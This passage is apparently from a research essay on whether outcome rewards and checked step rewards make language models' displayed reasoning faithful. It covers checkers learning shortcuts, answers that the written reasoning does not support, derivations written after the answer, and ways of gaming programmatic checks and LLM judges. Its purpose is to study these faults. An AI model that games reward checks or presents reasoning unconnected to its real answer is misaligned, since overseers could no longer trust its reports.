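A difference in task explains why this result seems to contradict the chess experiment, where outcome rewards made the displayed analysis worse. A checker often has to examine the steps to predict whether an unfamiliar solution is correct, while a solver is rewarded for its answer whether or not the steps it displays are useful. TIPS is therefore an inexpensive way to train a verifier, but it doesn't show that outcome rewards make a solver's own derivations sounder.

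Outcome rewards don't always teach even checkers to check steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly became better at predicting outcomes, but its accuracy at finding the first error peaked early and then fell. Fan and colleagues suspect that it learned a shortcut for recognizing wrong solutions. TIPS improved average accuracy at finding the first error by only 2.5 to 5.4 points on records of AI agents using tools. An agent can fail because it never took a necessary action, and then there may be no wrong step to find.

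A solution can also reach the correct answer by luck. The runoff solution that takes a plain average and still writes 1.90 gets a positive outcome label, so a checker that notices the false coefficient and rejects the solution loses the reward it would have earned by overlooking the flaw. A few such examples probably do little harm, but a training set with many of them would teach the checker to ignore flaws behind correct answers. Exact step labels remain valuable for these cases, and template code can supply them easily.

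TIPS also improved answer selection much less than error detection. When the Qwen3-4B-Thinking checker picked the best of eight solutions to mathematics problems, its accuracy rose from 72.8% before training to 73.3% after.

### Displayed steps and the reasoning behind the answer

Rewarding the steps a model shows can change what it writes without changing how it reaches its answer. If a model already has the peak flow, 1.90, before it writes any steps, it can still write a correct derivation of that number and receive the full reward.

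Models trained on outcomes alone can give answers that differ from the conclusions of their written reasoning. On GSM8K, the final answer was correct on 76.0% of problems but matched the conclusion of the reasoning on only 62.1%. So even if every matching answer was correct, at least 13.9% of the problems had a correct answer that the model's written reasoning didn't reach. The same subtraction for the Llama chess model gives at least 22.9% of positions. In some of these cases, the program may have found no conclusion to compare, but then the displayed reasoning didn't support the answer either.

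Kim and colleagues also varied how much a chess model could write during outcome-only training. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the model often listed legal moves at length without analysing them. It was right 86% of the time when it used between 256 and 512 tokens and 27% of the time when it used more than 1,024, though harder positions may simply have led to longer responses. With a limit of 1,024, it came to use about 200 tokens and chose moves about as well, so much of the longer text was evidently unnecessary.

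Step rewards raised consistency to about 98% in chess. A model can achieve that by choosing the move its analysis favours, or by choosing a move first and writing the highest win rate beside it. Both pass the consistency check. The separate reward for accurate win rates discourages the second strategy, because an invented number will usually differ from the engine's. A model that can produce accurate win rates for several moves has the information it needs to choose well, even if it doesn't use it.

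A model can more easily earn a reward through presentation when the reward depends on an impression of quality. Kim and colleagues trained one chess model using scores from GPT-4o-mini, which rated its analyses for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency. The model learned to write as if it were thinking aloud and questioning itself. GPT-4o rated its analyses at 2.25 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.42 for the model trained on checked claims.

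Programmatic checks also have weaknesses. Rewarding the number of correct calculations would reward a model for writing 5.0 + 10.0 = 15.0 ten times. EngTrace's milestone coverage searches the whole response for matching values, so it would reward a long list of plausible numbers. When Kim and colleagues evaluated their models, they guarded against a similar trick by counting only the first analysis of each move.

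The effect of training on checked steps also depends on which text is checked. In the chess experiment, the program checked the reasoning that the model wrote before its answer. Many current models reason at length in a separate text and then write a shorter solution for the user. EngTrace's evaluator checks only that solution, so a reward based on it would train the solution directly and the earlier reasoning only indirectly.

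There is good evidence that writing out reasoning often improves a model's answers. Training made Fan and colleagues' checker 17.6 points more accurate when it wrote a thought before giving labels, but 5.6 points less accurate when it gave labels alone. In EngTrace, turning on reasoning raised GPT-5.4's final-answer accuracy by 4.6 points. These results don't show that each statement in the written reasoning contributed to the answer.

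Another reply is that a sound derivation is valuable however the model found the answer. Engineers often do rough work first and write a clean calculation afterwards, which a reviewer can check line by line. This is a good argument for using the derivation to check whether one design is right, but a weaker one for using it to predict how the model will handle the next problem, because a shortcut that the derivation doesn't show may fail there.

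A more direct test is to change a step and see whether the answer changes. In the runoff problem, a tester could replace the coefficient 0.633 with 0.700 in a half-finished derivation and let the model continue. If the model uses the displayed value, it should get a flow of 0.700 × 72 × 15.0 / 360 = 2.10. If it explicitly corrects the coefficient, it is at least reading that line. If it writes 1.90 without comment, the displayed coefficient did not affect its answer.
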